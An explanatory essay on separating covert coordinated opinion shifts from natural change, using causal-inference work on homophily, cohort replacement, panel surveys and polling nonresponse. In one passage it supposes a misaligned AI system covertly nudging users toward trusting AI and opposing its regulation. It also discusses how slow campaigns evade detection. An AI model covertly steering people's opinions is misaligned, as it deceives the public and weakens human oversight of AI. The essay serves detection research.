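# Telling a slow coordinated shift in opinion from natural opinion change

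## Why a trend in opinion does not reveal its cause

Pollsters track public opinion by asking samples of people the same questions year after year, and on most subjects the answers change. Wars, recessions, court rulings and the gradual replacement of older people by younger ones all change them. Politicians, churches, advertisers and newspapers also influence opinion, mostly in the open. Some actors work in secret, and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made secret campaigns cheaper because one operator can run many accounts or conversations at once. If such an operator shifted opinion by a fraction of a percentage point a month, the trend could look like natural change.

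In two hypothetical countries, A and B, support for a tax on meat rises from 40 to 50 per cent over five years. In Country A, about 2 per cent of the adult population turns over each year as old people die and young people come of age. Support is 50 points higher among the newcomers than among the people they replace, so turnover adds one point a year. A drought and a food scare add the other five points. In Country B, young and old people have similar views on the tax, and no notable events occur. But a foreign ministry pays for several thousand online accounts that pose as residents, and in a typical month they win over one adult in 600, which also adds up to ten points over sixty months.

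Plot the two polls and the lines coincide. No statistical treatment of the lines will separate them, because the difference lies in a number that neither poll contains: the level that support would have reached without the campaign. This is the counterfactual. In Country B it is 40 per cent. In Country A, which had no campaign, it is 50. The quantity of interest is a subtraction,

effect of the campaign = observed opinion − counterfactual opinion,

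and a poll supplies only the observed part. Analysts have to estimate the rest, and their estimate is called the baseline. Real countries will usually be mixtures, with a counterfactual of 47, say, and a campaign that added three points. A campaign can even hide behind a flat line, if support would otherwise have fallen.

Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, defines a counterfactual outcome for a single person as the one an investigator would have observed after setting that person's exposure to a chosen value. Among people who talk to each other, one person's exposure also reaches their friends, so the definition has to cover setting everybody's exposure at once. For example, a resident of Country B who never saw a planted post may have heard its argument from a cousin who did, so comparing exposed with unexposed residents would understate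 the campaign's effect.

### Coordinated and natural change

A coordinated shift here means a change in opinion caused by an actor that uses many messages or channels to push opinion in a chosen direction while hiding its role. Natural change comes from events, generational turnover, open argument and open campaigning, with no hidden actor coordinating them. Neither definition depends on whether the claims involved are true, so either kind of change may rest on sound arguments or on rumour.

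They also count much deliberate persuasion as natural. When a party leader reverses position on trade and the party's voters follow within a year, someone has deliberately steered opinion, but everyone could see who was doing it. The same is true of advertising that carries the advertiser's name. Concealment separates these cases from Country B, and it comes in degrees. A think tank may publish under its own name but keep its donors private. A real grassroots movement may give its members a template letter, so that thousands of sincere people send nearly the same words, and an investigator who took them for a hidden campaign would have raised a false alarm. The wording of messages does not settle whether a campaign is hidden. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation of AI-run influence campaigns, including AI swarms (groups of software agents with stable identities and a shared goal), locates the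 evidence in the collective behaviour of many accounts over time, because a single account or post gives too little to go on.

In disputes about suspected campaigns, people often conflate three questions: whether opinion moved, whether a given source moved it, and whether that source was acting covertly and towards a goal. Almost any combination of answers is possible. A propaganda office can post ten thousand messages a day and persuade nobody while the price of bread shifts opinion in the direction the office wanted. Investigators who then discover the posts will be tempted to credit them with the shift. A television channel can change its viewers' opinions while being open about its politics. A chatbot can lean one way because of an accident in its training and nudge its users without anyone having intended it.

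Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Polls help show whether opinion moved. Linking the movement to a source requires a comparison with people the source did not reach. To establish a covert purpose, investigators need account records, instructions or leaked documents. Such evidence shows that a campaign existed, but not that it worked.

### Who might do it, and why slowly

States are the familiar suspects in a coordinated opinion shift. They have long-term foreign-policy goals and staff to pursue them. A company that runs a popular chatbot has a more direct route, since it could change the chatbot's instructions without telling anyone. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested this possibility in the field. The third suspect is a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system might try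 to make the public more trusting of AI or less keen on regulating it, and it would already be talking to the people whose views it was trying to change.

*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated forum in which 80 coordinated AI agents tried to influence 200 other language models playing people whose profiles came from Reddit. The campaign raised the share opposed to capitalism from 2 to 35 per cent, and the share opposed to feminism from zero to half a per cent. Language models playing people may be easier to sway than people are, so the size of these shifts should not be assumed to hold in a real country. The paper is more useful here for its observation that single messages can look organic while the influence shows only in the aggregate, so a platform may mistake an engineered result for a consensus that formed naturally.

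Such an actor would go slowly because a gradual shift is harder to detect. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) starts from the classical statistical result that, for a given tolerance of false alarms, even the best detector takes longer to detect a smaller change in a stream of data. A slow campaign also allows time for each month's movement to be given an ordinary explanation, since something is always happening in the news. And if opinion reaches lock-in, the point after which it holds without further pushing, the actor can withdraw before anyone investigates.

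Working slowly has disadvantages, though. Everyone involved in a five-year campaign must keep it secret for all five years, and a war or scandal can undo a year's gains in a week. An actor who needs to win an election next month cannot use the method.

### Friends who come to agree

Of the three questions, whether a given source moved opinion is the hardest to answer from records of ordinary behaviour. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved that this difficulty exists even for the simplest source of influence, a friend. They use "contagion" for influence that passes along a social tie, and "homophily" is the tendency of similar people to form ties. Two explanations are confounded when the available data fit both equally well.

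In their example, Ian's parents ask whether he would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. He might jump because Joey inspired him, or because the two became friends through a shared taste for thrills. Or they might both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it is collapsing and jumping is safer than staying.

Suppose 200 people form 100 pairs of friends. In each pair, the quick friend takes a position on the meat tax in spring and the slow friend takes one in autumn. A researcher records both and finds that 68 per cent of the slow friends are in favour where the quick friend was in favour, compared with only 32 per cent where the quick friend was against. The quick friends may have persuaded the slow ones, as the pattern suggests. The table gives three ways to produce those figures.

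| Explanation | What happens in the pairs | Slow friend in favour, quick friend in favour | Slow friend in favour, quick friend against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Quick friends decide by coin toss. Slow friends copy them 36% of the time and otherwise toss a coin. | 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68% | 0.64 × 0.5 = 32% |
| Alike from the start | Half the pairs are two animal lovers, half are two people who are not. Animal lovers favour the tax with probability 80%, the others 20%. Nobody copies. | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% |
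| Same outside cause | Half the pairs live in towns where a slaughterhouse fouled the river. There each person favours the tax with probability 80%, elsewhere 20%. Nobody copies. | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% |

The explanations fit the recorded data equally well, but they differ in what would happen if somebody intervened. Keeping the quick friends silent all summer would eliminate the pattern if influence caused it, but would leave it unchanged under the other two explanations. Likewise, if a platform deleted a campaign's accounts, the pattern would vanish only if the accounts had been influencing people.

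The proof follows the row about animal lovers. A quick friend's opinion in spring is evidence of whether that person loves animals. Since friends are alike, it is also evidence of whether the slow friend loves animals, and that helps determine the slow friend's opinion in autumn. So the spring opinion predicts the autumn opinion even if the two never discuss meat. Shalizi and Thomas used causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, to show that this holds for any unrecorded trait that shapes both friendships and opinions. The problem arises from studying pairs who are already friends, because among strangers one person's love of animals does not predict another's. *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations* (McFowland and Shalizi, 2016) borrows a phrase to describe this, calling a social network "a machine for creating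 selection bias".

Several plausible ways to correct for similarity between friends fail. One is to control for both friends' initial opinions, on the assumption that any prior similarity would already show in them. Ogburn gives the counterexample of Pat and Lee, two injured runners who become friends because of their injuries. Pat gains weight within months and Lee by the end of the year. Their starting weights don't reveal the shared cause, because the injuries affect their weight later and at different speeds. Another approach is to match people on every recorded characteristic. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of instant-messaging users that matched on 46 characteristics, and they object that a 47th may matter.

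Another method tries to separate influence from likeness by using one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas likeness should be the same in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas tested this on simulated networks of 400 people who had no influence on each other. In about 77 per cent of 5,000 runs, the named friend still appeared to have the greater influence, compared with about half expected by chance. This false signal arose because the people others tend to name differed systematically in the hidden trait from the people who named them.

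This problem occurs in real data. Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, applied the usual methods for detecting social network effects to between 4,300 and 5,400 American adolescents who had named a friend in the same survey. They found apparent effects in these conditions, which friends do not plausibly pass to one another.

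Analysts can also make the opposite error and mistake the effect of copying for the effect of a trait, which may be more worrying when the aim is to detect hidden campaigns. In a further simulation, Shalizi and Thomas gave each of a hundred people a fixed trait, linked them mostly to others like themselves, and assigned their first choices between two options at random. People then copied randomly chosen neighbours. The trait had no effect on anyone's choice, yet in regressions it soon became a statistically significant predictor of choice, and later in the same run it predicted the opposite choice. This happened because copying had spread one option through a cluster of friends who happened to share the trait. An analyst in Country B could easily face the same problem. If the planted accounts first won over a circle of urban graduates, support would spread among urban graduates, and the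 analyst would have a plausible theory about education and diet to explain the trend.

The same arithmetic applies to a news channel or a chatbot as to the quick friend. People choose their sources, so a channel's audience already tends to agree with it, and the channel and its audience may both be responding to the same events.

None of this implies that influence is weak. In the online notes *Homophily and Influence in Social Networks*, Shalizi (2025) writes of being convinced that social influence happens, and equally convinced that most social-scientific studies of it provide "no information whatsoever". Shalizi calls this position an uncomfortable straddle.

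### What would separate the explanations

Shalizi and Thomas say that to isolate influence between friends, the recorded data must capture either every hidden trait that affects the opinion or every hidden trait that affects who befriends whom. With either set accounted for, a shared love of animals can no longer explain why friends' opinions match, and any remaining link between friends is influence. In the example, it would be enough to ask people how they feel about animals. Outside causes must also be accounted for. Ogburn thinks comparing people within the same community can do this where the communities are known and clearly bounded, but often they are not. Assuming that all the relationships between the variables are linear does not help.

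Researchers can sometimes separate influence from similarity by finding a comparison person who is just as similar but cannot be the influence. Shalizi and Thomas cite a study of how a wife's death affects her husband, which used former wives as the comparison group. If a man's fate follows his present wife's more closely than his former wife's, the difference is presumably a real effect. The method depends heavily on finding a good comparison group.

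Where such knowledge is missing, Shalizi and Thomas sketch partial remedies. One is to split the population randomly into two halves, use one half's past opinions to predict the other half's present ones, and average the results over many such splits. Because this procedure ignores who is friends with whom, it avoids the selection that causes the bias. It also discards most of the signal, and they offer it more as a demonstration than as a practical test. A news story that reached some people before others would still make its results misleading.

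They also suggest setting bounds instead of seeking an exact answer, by working out how strong hidden likeness would have to be to produce the whole pattern. Clark (2026), in *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily*, does this for two votes in the US House of Representatives. On 29 September 2008 the House rejected a bailout of the banks, and four days later it passed an amended version after 58 members switched from no to yes. Clark linked members who had co-sponsored each other's bills. Among those who first voted no, a tie to a colleague who had voted yes was associated with a 27.3 per cent chance of a yes in the second vote, compared with 23.7 per cent for a tie to a colleague who had voted no, a ratio of about 1.15 after adjustment for party.

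Clark then assumed a hidden trait and expressed its strength relative to that of party. With a trait a quarter as strong as party, the lower confidence limit on the ratio was 1.018, just above 1, so some influence remained. With a trait half as strong, the limit fell to 0.971, and the votes could be explained without influence. Clark considers both strengths reasonable. The study covered 433 people over four days, and all their votes are public. Data on a national population over five years would be far less complete.

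The remaining suggestion is to use the network as a proxy for the missing trait. If people befriend others like themselves, clusters of friends should share the unrecorded trait, and an analyst can compare people within a cluster. McFowland and Shalizi later proved that this can work under five assumptions. The network must have formed exactly according to one of two standard models. The analyst must know which model it was, and also the number of groups or the geometry behind the ties. Any other fixed trait that affects behaviour must be either part of a person's place in the network or unrelated to it, and the relationships must be linear. In their simulations, small departures from these assumptions did only modest harm, but the correction became useless as ties between groups became nearly as common as ties within them. A covert operator would break the assumptions on purpose, since planted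 accounts choose their contacts to reach more people.

Networks also make a sample less informative, which is a separate problem from identifying causes. People who influence or resemble each other provide partly overlapping information. Ogburn gives the effective size of a sample of n connected people as n / (1 + b/σ²), where σ² is the variance of the answers and b is the average, across people, of the total covariance between one person's answer and everyone else's. If b is four times σ², a thousand linked accounts provide as much information as two hundred independent ones. Researchers who overlook this will report a small drift with more confidence than the data justify.

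Shalizi and Thomas recommend building the baseline the way evolutionary biologists do. Biologists who suspect natural selection first build a neutral model, with mutation, inheritance and chance but no selection, and then check whether the data depart from what it produces. The equivalent for opinion would include turnover, known events and ordinary copying between friends, but no campaign. *IO Factory* has a better baseline because it runs the same artificial society with and without the operators and takes the difference as the campaign's effect. Researchers can't rerun a real country without the campaign. Random assignment would also solve the problem, but a hidden campaign does not choose its targets at random.

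Distinguishing a coordinated shift from a natural one therefore requires evidence from outside the trend line, and five kinds could help. Researchers can compare people who were exposed to the suspected source with people who were not, and compare when the change began with when the source became active. They can look for traces the source left in account records, instructions or borrowed wording. They can also check on which issues opinion changed and on which it did not, and whether the change lasts after the source stops being active.

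## Support for same-sex marriage in the United States: what a large, well-studied shift looks like

Any sign that is supposed to reveal a hidden campaign should be absent from a large shift that had no hidden campaign behind it. American opinion on same-sex marriage is a good test because support rose by nearly fifty percentage points in three decades, organised groups on both sides campaigned in public, and sociologists have studied the rise closely.

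The longest record comes from the General Social Survey (GSS), whose interviewers have asked new samples of American adults the same questions since 1972. In 1988 they first asked whether homosexual couples should have the right to marry. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) reports 11.6 per cent in favour that year and 59.2 per cent in 2016. The other GSS figures in the table come from Burge (2019), who puts 1988 slightly higher, at 12.4 per cent. The polling company Gallup has its own series, which its *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) brings up to May 2026. Gallup's 2006 figure is approximate and comes from Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026).

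| Year | GSS, in favour | Gallup, in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 11.6% | |
| 1996 | | 27% |
| 2004 | 29.6% | |
| 2006 | | about 42% |
| 2010 | 46.4% | |
| 2014 | 56.5% | |
| 2016 | 59.2% | |
| 2018 | two thirds | |
| 2022 and 2023 | | 71% |
| 2024 | | 69% |
| 2026 | | 65% |

The recent fall in support is mostly among Republicans. Their support dropped from 55 per cent in 2021 and 2022 to 37 per cent in 2026, about where it had been in 2015. Support among independents fell six points to 67 per cent, and support among Democrats stayed at 87 per cent. FOX 13's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026) reports a latest sample of 1,001 adults, of whom only a few hundred can be Republicans, so small yearly changes within the party could be sampling error. An 18-point fall is harder to explain that way. But Gallup questions new people each year, so some of the fall could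 come from supporters of same-sex marriage leaving the party, or opponents joining it, without anyone changing their mind about marriage.

### Size and speed

Rosenfeld fitted a straight line to the GSS figures and found that support rose by 1.76 points a year, or about 0.15 points a month. That is almost the same rate as in the imaginary Country B, where the foreign ministry's campaign moved opinion by 0.17 points a month, even though the real shift had no known hidden director.

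Support for same-sex marriage still rose exceptionally fast. Rosenfeld compared it with 483 attitudes that GSS interviewers had asked about at least three times over ten years or more. Those attitudes moved an average of 0.34 points a year, with a median of 0.24, and 95 per cent moved less than 0.97. Support for same-sex marriage also changed more between its first and last readings than any of the others. Opinion on abortion is more typical. In 1972, 48.9 per cent of Americans thought a poor woman who could not afford more children should be able to have a legal abortion, compared with 43.9 per cent in 2016.

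A rule that treated any change faster than 0.97 points a year as suspicious would flag about 24 of the 483 attitudes. It would also flag changes that have obvious explanations. Between 1964 and 1972, the share of Americans who thought the country should have stayed out of Vietnam rose from 22.5 to 56.9 per cent, more than four points a year, as the war went badly. The share who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 to 50 per cent during 1963, the year of the March on Washington, and had dropped below 20 per cent by 1965. The recent fall in support among Republicans, at 4.5 points a year, is more than twice as fast as the earlier national rise.

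A patient operator could also stay under the limit. A campaign that added 0.08 points a month to an otherwise flat trend would fall among the slower 95 per cent of attitudes, yet it would move opinion by almost ten points in ten years. At 0.02 points a month, it would match the speed of the median attitude. The size of a shift is no better than its speed for telling a campaign from natural change, since any slow movement becomes large if it goes on long enough.

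### Replacement and changed minds

Sociologists call people born in the same period a cohort. Turnover of the kind that raised support in Country A is cohort replacement, and the rest of any movement in the average comes from change within cohorts. Analysts can separate the two exactly if they know each cohort's share of the adult population (s) and its level of support (m) at two dates:

total change = Σ (s₂ − s₁) × (m₁ + m₂)/2 + Σ (m₂ − m₁) × (s₁ + s₂)/2

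The symbol Σ means adding up the results for all cohorts. The first sum, replacement, multiplies the change in each cohort's share by that cohort's average support. The second sum, change within cohorts, multiplies the change in each cohort's support by that cohort's average share. Here is an invented country with two cohorts and surveys twenty years apart.

| | Share of adults, first survey | Share of adults, second survey | Support, first survey | Support, second survey |
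|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born before 1960 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Born in 1960 or later | 40% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| All adults | 100% | 100% | 32% | 48% |

Support rose by 16 points. The older cohort's share of the population fell by 20 percentage points and its support averaged 25 per cent, which gives −5 points. The younger cohort's share rose by the same amount and its support averaged 55 per cent, which gives +11. Replacement therefore contributed 6 points. Support also rose by 10 points within each cohort, and since each made up half the population on average, change within cohorts contributed 5 + 5 = 10 points.

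In real data, people who come of age between the surveys have no earlier answer to compare with, so researchers often use a regression that predicts each answer from the survey year and the respondent's year of birth. The effect of survey year, multiplied by the years elapsed, estimates the change within cohorts. The effect of birth year, multiplied by the rise in the average birth year, estimates the change from cohort replacement.

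A rough calculation shows that replacement cannot explain the whole rise in support for same-sex marriage. If 2 per cent of adults turn over each year, as in Country A, a rise of 1.76 points a year would require the newcomers to be 88 points more favourable than the people they replaced. Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, likewise judge the change too fast for replacement alone to explain it. Rosenfeld cites a 2011 estimate by Baunach that replacement accounts for less than half of the change. Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* (2013) attributes much of the previous decade's rise to the arrival of the Millennial generation and treats people changing their minds as equally important.

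Opinion within a cohort might change simply because people mellow or harden as they age. Rosenfeld checked this with a related GSS question, asked since 1973, on whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. Every generation grew more hostile from 1973 to about 1990, then all became less hostile from around 1992. The average ages of the three generations Rosenfeld compared were then about 60, 40 and 20. Ageing does not produce a reversal in the same year at three different ages, so something in the period must have caused it. The share of all adults who answered "always wrong" fell from 77.4 per cent in 1991 to 66.1 per cent in 1993.

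Before the reversal, more tolerant generations were already replacing less tolerant ones, but each generation was becoming less tolerant. These changes largely cancelled out, so the national share answering "always wrong" rose only from 74 per cent in 1980 to 77 per cent in 1988.

### Do adults change their minds for good?

The decomposition works on group averages, so it cannot show whether the same individuals moved and stayed moved. That takes a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used one to compare two models of how a person comes to give an answer:

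settled dispositions: answer now = personal baseline + temporary influences

active updating: answer now = previous answer + new influences

In the settled model, a person who has just watched a moving documentary may answer differently this year but will return to the baseline by the next interview. In the updating model, the documentary's effect is permanent, and the new answer becomes the starting point for the next one. Both models allow large swings from one interview to the next.

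Three interviews are enough to tell the models apart. Take someone who opposed same-sex marriage in 2006 and supported it in 2008. If the settled model is right, both answers are equally good clues to the baseline, and the best guess for 2010 is their average. If the updating model is right, the 2008 answer is the better guide and the 2006 answer adds nothing. Kiley and Vaisey estimated how much weight each earlier answer deserves:

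expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

A φ (phi) of 0.5 means equal weight and points to settled dispositions. The closer φ is to 1, the stronger the evidence that at least some people updated. β measures how predictable the answers are overall, and α is the same constant for everyone.

One example is a question about whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes were temporary, about half of those people, or 129, would give the new answer again at the third interview by chance, but 147 did. The 18 extra people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, are the evidence of lasting change, and this question had a higher φ than three quarters of the others.

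Kiley and Vaisey ran the test on 183 items from three GSS panels, each of which followed its members for four years between 2006 and 2014. They found no sign of updating on 75 items. Less than 1 per cent of people made a lasting change on most items, and no item exceeded 5 per cent. The strongest evidence of updating came from questions whose subject had changed, such as confidence in the executive branch, where a new president took office between interviews. Behaviours with some outside support, including churchgoing, gun ownership and party membership, also showed lasting change. On a few items, such as whether most people can be trusted, only people under about 30 updated.

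All six items on gay rights showed lasting change, as Kiley and Vaisey had predicted. During those years, Barack Obama, other Democratic leaders and some Republicans came out in support of same-sex marriage, and earlier research suggested that adults follow when prominent politicians visibly change position. Support for legalising marijuana had been rising at a similar pace, but panel respondents showed little lasting change on that issue, and Kiley and Vaisey conclude that cohort replacement drove most of the rise.

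A second test gave a more cautious result. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, fitted models to all three answers instead of only predicting the last. The more than 500 questions mentioned in their abstract are the same 183 items, counted once for each panel in which they appear, for a total of 536 tests. The settled model was favoured in 71 per cent of the tests and the updating model in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three items favoured updating in every panel: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars. Same-sex marriage was not among them, although opinion on it was in the middle of one of the largest shifts on record.

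Longer panels suggest that adults change more than this. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) analysed 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries, with some panels lasting decades. Lersch's model, which gives each person a line that can slope gently up or down over the years, fitted 297 of the measures best. The settled model fitted 112 best, and the pure updating model none. Four years may be too short to notice a slow personal trend.

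The disagreement is smaller than those counts suggest. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, 2023) points out that Kiley and Vaisey also found some lasting change on most items, and that the changes in Lersch's data were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread) in ten years. The paper proposes asking how much people change instead of whether they do. After setting aside random fluctuation, it calculates what share of the variation in answers comes from people changing during the panel rather than from differences present at the start. The share averaged 7.3 per cent across the GSS items and was only 5 per cent for same-sex marriage.

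A shift in opinion can transform a country's laws and still explain only a small part of why its citizens disagree, which is how that figure can be so low. In an evenly divided country, a uniform rise of seven points over four years accounts for only about 0.3 per cent of the variation in yes-or-no answers, because a supporter's and an opponent's answers differ by far more than seven points.

### A possible signal, and the false alarm it would raise

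These findings suggest a test for hidden influence. Most adults' opinions are fairly settled, so on most issues the average should move at the pace of cohort replacement. Demographers can estimate this baseline in advance by holding each cohort's opinion fixed and letting the population age. A campaign aimed at adults has to move opinion away from the baseline, and in a way that lasts if the operator wants the gains to survive the campaign. The sign of such a campaign would therefore be an unusual amount of lasting change among adults on an issue that normally moves by replacement.

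The signal would be strong in Country B. The planted accounts win over one adult in 600 each month, or 4 per cent in two years, which would put the meat tax near the top of Kiley and Vaisey's 183 items.

Support for same-sex marriage would also have triggered the alarm. More than half of the rise came from change within cohorts, all generations moved together, and the 2020 test found lasting change on every gay-rights item. An analyst with only these data could have pointed to a sudden break in 1992 and asked who was behind it. The recent decline would trigger the alarm again. Unless new adults are now less favourable than the people they replace, a fall from 71 to 65 per cent must come from adults changing their minds. Gallup notes that the fall coincided with a push by conservative leaders against diversity programmes, which was very public.

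Rosenfeld also explains the original rise through public events and private conversations. In the 1992 presidential campaign, Bill Clinton promised to end the ban on gay people in the military and spoke of them as part of a common America. National leaders had until then been almost uniformly hostile. Gay men and lesbians were also coming out to the people around them. The share of adults who said they had a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance rose from 22.6 per cent in 1985 to 67 per cent in 2008. In Rosenfeld's regression, having such a friend or acquaintance raised the predicted chance of supporting same-sex marriage from 35 to 53 per cent for a doubter who was otherwise average.

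Neither explanation is proven, and after decades of research the exact contribution of each cause remains uncertain. Clinton's campaign coincided with the turn, which Rosenfeld calls suggestive. The evidence for an effect of knowing someone gay comes from surveys taken at single points in time, and people tend to come out first to friends they expect to be sympathetic. Rosenfeld controlled for party, region, generation and other recorded traits, but Shalizi and Thomas's objection still applies because an unrecorded trait could make a person both easier to confide in and more likely to support same-sex marriage.

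Organised persuasion was certainly part of the shift. After Massachusetts' highest court legalised same-sex marriage, campaigners introduced state legislators to married couples from their own districts and kept to a theme of love and commitment. An investigator looking for many people repeating one message would have found it. But the organisations used their own names, and their revenues are on record. Groups opposed to same-sex marriage had more than ten times the revenue of its supporters in the early 1990s and nearly three times in 2010, so an analyst who went by money would have expected opinion to move the other way. Under the definition used here, all of this is natural change, so the repeated message would have raised a false alarm.

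Surveys nearly failed to record some of the evidence that this shift was natural. The GSS did not ask about same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2004, so the 1992 turn in opinion shows up only in its related question about sex. The large academic surveys also did not ask early enough whether people had gay friends, so Rosenfeld had to take those figures from *Newsweek* polls.

Tightening the rule to flag only lasting change with no visible public cause looks unpromising, given Kiley and Vaisey's results. They found updating on several items that had attracted little attention and on which they knew of no clear change among political leaders. These included abortion after rape or because of poverty, premarital and teenage sex, the ideal number of children, and whether children should obey or think for themselves. Parenthood may explain some of these, and the media or personal contacts others.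 The tightened rule would flag them all, and a covert operator could avoid it by choosing an issue already in the news.

The signal would also miss some real campaigns. If an operator nudged every adult by the same small amount, the constant α in the 2020 model would absorb the shift and φ would not change. One version of the settled model in the 2021 test also allows the average to change between interviews, so an item can count as settled while the whole population drifts. The panels are better at detecting a few complete conversions than many slight ones. A slower campaign would also be harder to detect. At a quarter of its speed, Country B's campaign would win over 1 per cent of adults in two years, roughly the level already found in Kiley and Vaisey's example questions, and would still add five points in a decade.

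A more patient operator could target teenagers instead of adults. GSS panels begin at age 18, and by then people appear to have settled views on many subjects, including race and the family. Opinions planted at 14 would show up in adult surveys as cohort replacement, which the baseline treats as natural. Kiley and Vaisey call for more panel studies of children and adolescents for scientific reasons, and such studies would also make this tactic easier to detect.

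Even where the method works, it is slow. It needs three interviews, which took four years in the GSS, and the two studies described here appeared in 2020 and 2021, using panels that ended in 2014. Country B's five-year campaign would have been nearly over by the third interview.

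## Polling swings that were not real, and the smallest drift a poll can find

Monthly polls could give a warning sooner than panel interviews held two years apart, provided the swings they record are real. Most of one large swing during the 2012 American presidential campaign was not real. In mid-September, President Barack Obama, a Democrat, led the Republican Mitt Romney by about four points. Most commentators thought Obama did badly in their debate on 3 October, and Romney led in nine of the twelve polls conducted over the following week. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) investigated how many voters had changed sides.

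### Who answered after the debate

In Pew Research Center's polls, Obama led Romney 51 to 42 in September, but the two were tied at 46 in October, just after the debate. The share of respondents who said they had voted for Obama in 2008 also fell, from 47 to 42 per cent, while the share who recalled voting for his opponent, John McCain, rose from 32 to 37 per cent. Either the debate had changed people's memories, or fewer of Obama's old supporters were answering. Pew had interviewed different people each time, so it could not tell from its data which had happened.

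A small change in who answers a poll can produce a large swing. Suppose an electorate is half Democrats and half Republicans, and everyone votes for their own party. Normally 10 per cent of each group agree to an interview, and the poll shows a tie. After a bad debate for the Democrat, 10 per cent of Republicans still agree but only 9 per cent of Democrats do. The Democrat's share in the poll falls to 9/19, or 47.4 per cent, a drop of 2.6 points, although nobody has changed their mind. Survey researchers call this differential nonresponse.

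Gelman and colleagues could check for it because they had polled the same people repeatedly. During the last 45 days of the campaign, Xbox users could take a short daily poll on the console's home page, and 345,858 people completed 750,148 interviews. They gave their age, sex, race, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote when they first took part. The analysis covered the 83,283 people who had joined before the debate, so the debate could not have influenced the party they reported. About 7,500 of them answered on an average day.

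The panel looked nothing like the electorate, since 93 per cent were men and two thirds were under 30. The researchers corrected for this with multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP), which has three steps:

1. Divide the electorate into cells, such as white male graduates aged 30 to 44 in California. Sex, race, age, education and state gave 6,528 cells.
2. Estimate support for each candidate in every cell with a regression that borrows information from similar cells where respondents are few.
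3. Average the cells, weighting each by its share of the electorate.

The method assumes that, within a cell, the people who answer resemble those who do not. This assumption failed when the cells were based on demographics alone. Among those Californian graduates, for example, Republicans made up a larger share of respondents after the debate than before it. With these cells, the Xbox data showed Obama's support dropping six points in the four days after the debate, much as the media polls had. When the researchers added party, ideology and 2008 vote to the cells, the drop shrank to between two and three points, and Obama kept his lead throughout.

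Individual answers also showed little switching between candidates. From the 12,425 people who responded in both the week before and the week after the debate, Gelman and colleagues estimated that 0.5 per cent of the electorate switched from Obama to Romney and 0.2 per cent switched the other way. A separate panel run by the research organisation RAND, in which about 80 per cent of members answered each time, also showed much smaller swings than Pew's polls, where the response rate was under 10 per cent.

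One objection is that supporters who stop answering polls may also stay home on election day, so the polls could have been accurate about the coming vote even if they were wrong about opinion. Gelman and colleagues call this speculative and note that Democrats were answering polls at their earlier rate again by the third debate, less than three weeks later.

The same error could develop slowly. If the fall in the Democrats' response rate from 10 to 9 per cent took two years, the polls would show a drift of 0.11 points a month, which an analyst might attribute to a hidden campaign. Correcting for party would then be riskier than it was in 2012. Suppose a real campaign turns 3 per cent of the electorate from Democrats into Republicans, in both party and vote. An analyst who weights the sample back to equal numbers of each party will remove the campaign's effect from the estimate and report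 a tie. The Xbox researchers avoided this by using the party people had named at the start, but a panel that runs for years loses members, and their replacements join after the campaign has begun.

Official election results are a safer benchmark because a campaign can't alter votes already cast. *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* (2026) uses them to estimate how readily each side's voters answer polls. It leaves to future work measuring how the correction weakens as the last election gets further away. It also reports that the bias in an online panel is now the opposite of the bias in 1988 telephone polls, so an analyst can't assume last decade's correction still applies.

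### How far polls miss

Pollsters usually publish a margin of error that covers only sampling error, the chance variation in who a random sample includes. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level American elections between 1998 and 2014 to measure how far polls actually miss. The polls came from the last three weeks of each campaign, when opinion had little time left to change.

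A poll of 800 people typically has a stated margin of error of 3.5 points either way, which implies a typical miss of about 1.8 points. The actual typical miss was 3.5 points (as a root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight), so an accurate margin would have been about seven points either way. Intervals that should have contained the election result 95 per cent of the time did so for only 73 per cent of Senate polls and 88 per cent of presidential polls.

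On average, all the polls of a given race shared about two points of error. The same groups are hard for all pollsters to reach, and pollsters make similar guesses about who will vote, so averaging more polls does not remove this error. A constant shared error does not distort a trend, because it cancels when the analyst subtracts one poll from another. But a shared error that grew from zero to two points over two years would add a false drift of 0.08 points a month.

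### The smallest drift in two years of polls

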